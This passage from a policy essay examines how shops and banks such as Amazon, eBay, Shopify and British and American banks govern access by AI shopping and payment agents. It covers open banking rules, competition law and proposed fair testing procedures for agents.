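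The judges found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had claimed that the assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges considered this too abstract. According to HaystackID, Amazon's expert couldn't fully reproduce the security risks. The judges concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology."

Amazon objects to Muse on similar grounds. It says that Meta never told it Muse would access its store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it seems to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and show people products without regard to their shopping history.

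### Would a competence test have settled it?

A test could have dealt with only some of Amazon's objections to the two agents:

| Amazon's objection | What could answer it |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't identify itself | A signature on each request |
| Amazon hasn't given permission | An agreement, or a law that requires access |
| Customers' accounts may be at risk | An outside security test |
| The agent may choose a poor product or price | A competence test |
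| The agent bypasses personalised pages | Negotiation over commercial terms |

The security test would probably have been the most useful. Amazon and Meta disagree about whether Muse exposes passwords, and a tester with access to Muse's systems could find out. A competence test would also have given the judges more concrete evidence than a claim that Comet might overpay. That worry is reasonable, because agents in Microsoft's simulated market often accepted the first offer they received. But overpaying mainly hurts the customer, so even a bad score would have been a weak reason for Amazon to refuse Comet.

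A good competence score wouldn't have got Perplexity's Comet agent into Amazon's store, because Amazon's main demand was that agents respect its decision not to take part. Certified delegation would have changed the result, because it bars platforms from refusing a low-risk agent merely for being automated, but no such rule bound Amazon.

A test could instead have given Amazon a more respectable-sounding reason to refuse Comet. A judge might be slower to question "your agent failed our safety standard" than "we would rather you didn't shop here". Amazon would also have chosen the tasks. A shop and its customers can disagree about whose wishes an agent should follow, so Amazon could have marked Comet down for ignoring sponsored products and called that incompetence.

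### What shops' written rules demand

Amazon, eBay and Shopify have all written rules for agents. eBay changed its user agreement in February 2026. The agreement prohibits using automated tools on the site without eBay's express permission. These tools include "buy-for-me agents" and any system that tries to place orders without human review. Shopify, which runs online stores for other businesses, added a note to its stores' robots.txt files in July 2025. The note bars agents from completing a payment without a final review step and points developers to Shopify's own checkout tools.

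| | Identity | Permission | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Agents must identify themselves | Amazon may refuse any agent | Not among its main demands |
| eBay | Not mentioned in the clause | Required in advance | Names orders without human review as a banned use |
| Shopify | Not mentioned in the note | Steers developers to its own tools | Required before payment |

Amazon has a separate policy for agents that work for its sellers, in force since March 2026. These agents must also identify themselves and stop if Amazon tells them to.

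None of these rules requires an agent to be good at shopping. Shopify's is the easiest to defend as protection for customers, because a final review can catch an error such as twelve mixers in the basket, whichever agent made it. It also gives honest developers a way to comply. eBay's clause is stricter than it first appears, because agents need eBay's permission even if a human reviews the order. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is reasonable, but they have little reason to do so if Amazon then blocks them.

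Shopify has gone furthest towards giving agents approved access. In January 2026, Shopify and Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared way for agents to find products and check out. Meta and Amazon have no such arrangement for Muse. In *Amazon's fight with Meta*, Bishop (2026) asks whether the big platforms will ever agree on rules for agents.

### Open banking

Under open banking rules in the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the matching British regulations, a bank must let licensed outside firms read a customer's payment account or start payments from it if the customer agrees and can access the account online. The bank can't require the firm to sign a contract first.

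Suppose the start-up behind the bakery's agent wanted to use it in Britain. It would need a licence or a partner that had one, and a payment would then go roughly like this:

1. The firm applies to the FCA for a licence to start payments. It submits a business plan and its security arrangements, shows that its managers are fit for the job, holds a minimum amount of capital and buys insurance.
2. It obtains a digital certificate that states who it is and what its licence covers.
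3. When it connects to the bakery's bank, the bank checks the certificate.
4. The owner proves their identity to the bank, usually with two factors such as a phone and a fingerprint, and approves the payment.
5. The bank treats the payment like one that the owner had entered by hand.

The bank checks the firm's identity, and a public authority judges whether the firm is fit, so the bank cannot judge a rival unfit for commercial reasons.

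But the authority judges the firm much more than the agent. The usual application does not require the agent to recognise forged invoices, so an agent that never recognises them could operate under a valid licence. The owner's approval is the main protection against such mistakes.

By law, the bank normally has to refund a customer first for a payment the customer never authorised, and can then recover the money from the outside firm if that firm was responsible. The firm's insurance is partly meant to cover such claims. Since October 2024, British rules have also generally required banks to refund consumers and very small businesses, up to £85,000, when fraud tricks them into approving a payment. A small bakery might therefore recover its $4,200, although it is less clear what happens if the thief tricks only the agent.

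A bank can still refuse a licensed firm, but only for objective reasons, backed by evidence, that concern unauthorised or fraudulent access. It can't shut out a firm because customers are moving their savings elsewhere. The bank has to tell the customer about the refusal, report it to the regulator, and let the firm back in once the reason no longer applies.

Britain goes further on savings by requiring its nine largest banks to support "sweeping", in which a licensed firm automatically moves money between a customer's own accounts. The customer approves limits in advance and doesn't have to confirm each transfer. In the United States, this use of an agent threatens banks' cheap deposits.

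Most shops could not copy the whole system. Licensing makes sense for a firm that can empty someone's bank account, but it would be excessive for an agent that compares flour prices.

### The American rule on bank data

The United States has a similar law, but its details are unsettled. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data in electronic form. The act defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. Congress was not thinking of AI, and it is disputed whether even a commercial data company counts as a representative.

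In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, issued a rule to implement this right. It would have required banks to share a customer's data free of charge with companies the customer had authorised, starting with the largest banks in April 2026. A banking group and a Kentucky bank sued. In August 2025 the bureau began to reconsider the rule, asking who can act as a customer's representative and whether banks may charge for access. That October a federal court barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it finished reconsidering it.

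Even the 2024 rule would not have opened banks to agents the way European law does. It covered data, including the account details another company needs to arrange a payment, but it didn't oblige a bank to carry out an agent's instructions. Most of the refusals by the large banks in October 2026 concerned moving money, so the rule would probably have allowed them.

The rule contained a useful test for refusals. A bank could deny access to manage a risk, but the denial had to relate directly to a specific risk that the bank knew about, and the bank had to apply its policy consistently to everyone. A reason such as "this company stores passwords in readable form" would be specific enough, but "AI agents are unpredictable" would probably be too vague.

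### Competition law and the Doubao phone

If no special access rule exists, a rejected provider may turn to competition law. American law generally lets even a very large company choose whom it deals with, with narrow exceptions. EU law gives dominant companies less freedom to choose.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to let an app for charging electric cars work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court held that when a dominant company has built a platform for other companies' apps, refusing an app can be unlawful. The company can justify refusing if the app would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or if the connection is technically impossible. Otherwise it has to make the connection possible within a reasonable time, and may be able to charge for the work. The case wasn't about AI agents, and a shop could argue that it built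 its website for people. But a bank or shop that already admits some outside agents would be in a position more like Google's.

A dispute in China shows how hard it can be to tell a security measure from a commercial one. In December 2025 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE released a phone whose Doubao assistant could read the screen and tap through other companies' apps. Within days, users found that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging them out. Tencent said it had taken no special action and that its existing security controls might have responded to the assistant. ByteDance then stopped the assistant from operating WeChat and soon restricted its use in financial apps and some games.

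Tencent had good reason to worry about software that could tap through a payment. But it also had its own AI assistant, so it stood to gain from keeping ByteDance's out. Without a published rule, ByteDance couldn't know what to change to regain access, and outsiders couldn't judge whether Tencent treated all such assistants alike.

### Safeguards against misuse of a test

The simplest safeguard is to publish the standard before anyone applies. The bank in the bakery example might state that an agent may make no more than three duplicate payments in 3,000 cases, and explain that such payments lead to disputes it has to investigate. The bank can keep the invoices themselves secret. If it tightens the standard, it should give notice and a reason, since a new requirement introduced just after a popular rival applies will look like an excuse to refuse that rival.

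A bank that refuses an agent should give reasons that the provider can act on. If it tells a start-up, "Your agent paid 14 invoices twice, each time after the supplier had sent a reminder," the start-up knows what to fix and can object if some of those reminders were really new bills. It could do neither if told only, "Your agent doesn't meet our quality standards." The bank can show a few of the failed cases and then remove them from the test.

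The provider also needs someone outside the bank to hear an appeal, because the people who wrote the test are less likely to find its errors. The appeal should be quick. If access is worth $20,000 a year to the start-up, a 13-week appeal costs it $5,000, more than the $3,000 test. If the bank has evidence of fraud, it should be able to suspend an agent immediately, but it should have to explain why within a few days.

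These procedures cost money, and a small shop that wants no agents can reasonably refuse to serve them, since its customers can buy flour elsewhere. The argument for making the procedures compulsory is stronger for a platform that customers can't easily leave, and stronger still when several large platforms refuse agents in the same week, as the American banks did.

Platforms that offer their own agents should have to put them through the same test as outside agents and publish both results. Suppose a shop allows mistakes in up to 2% of purchases. In 2,000 trial purchases each, an outside agent makes 50 mistakes (2.5%) and the shop's own agent makes 60 (3%). The shop can bar both or raise the limit to 3% and admit both, but it can't honestly bar only the outside agent.

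The same test can still favour the shop's agent if the tasks depend on information that only that agent has. If a tenth of the tasks are requests like "order my usual flour", and an outside agent without the order history gets half of them wrong, it will fail 5% of the test even if it does everything else perfectly. The shop should either share the history when the customer agrees or leave those tasks out.

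Equal treatment should also apply when the platform sends its own agent to other companies' sites. Amazon compares agents like Muse to food delivery apps and says they should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". Yet since 2025 Amazon has offered Buy for Me, a feature that uses AI to buy products from other shops' websites for Amazon's customers. In January 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out. If opting out is enough protection for those retailers, Amazon needs to explain why agents need its permission before using its site.
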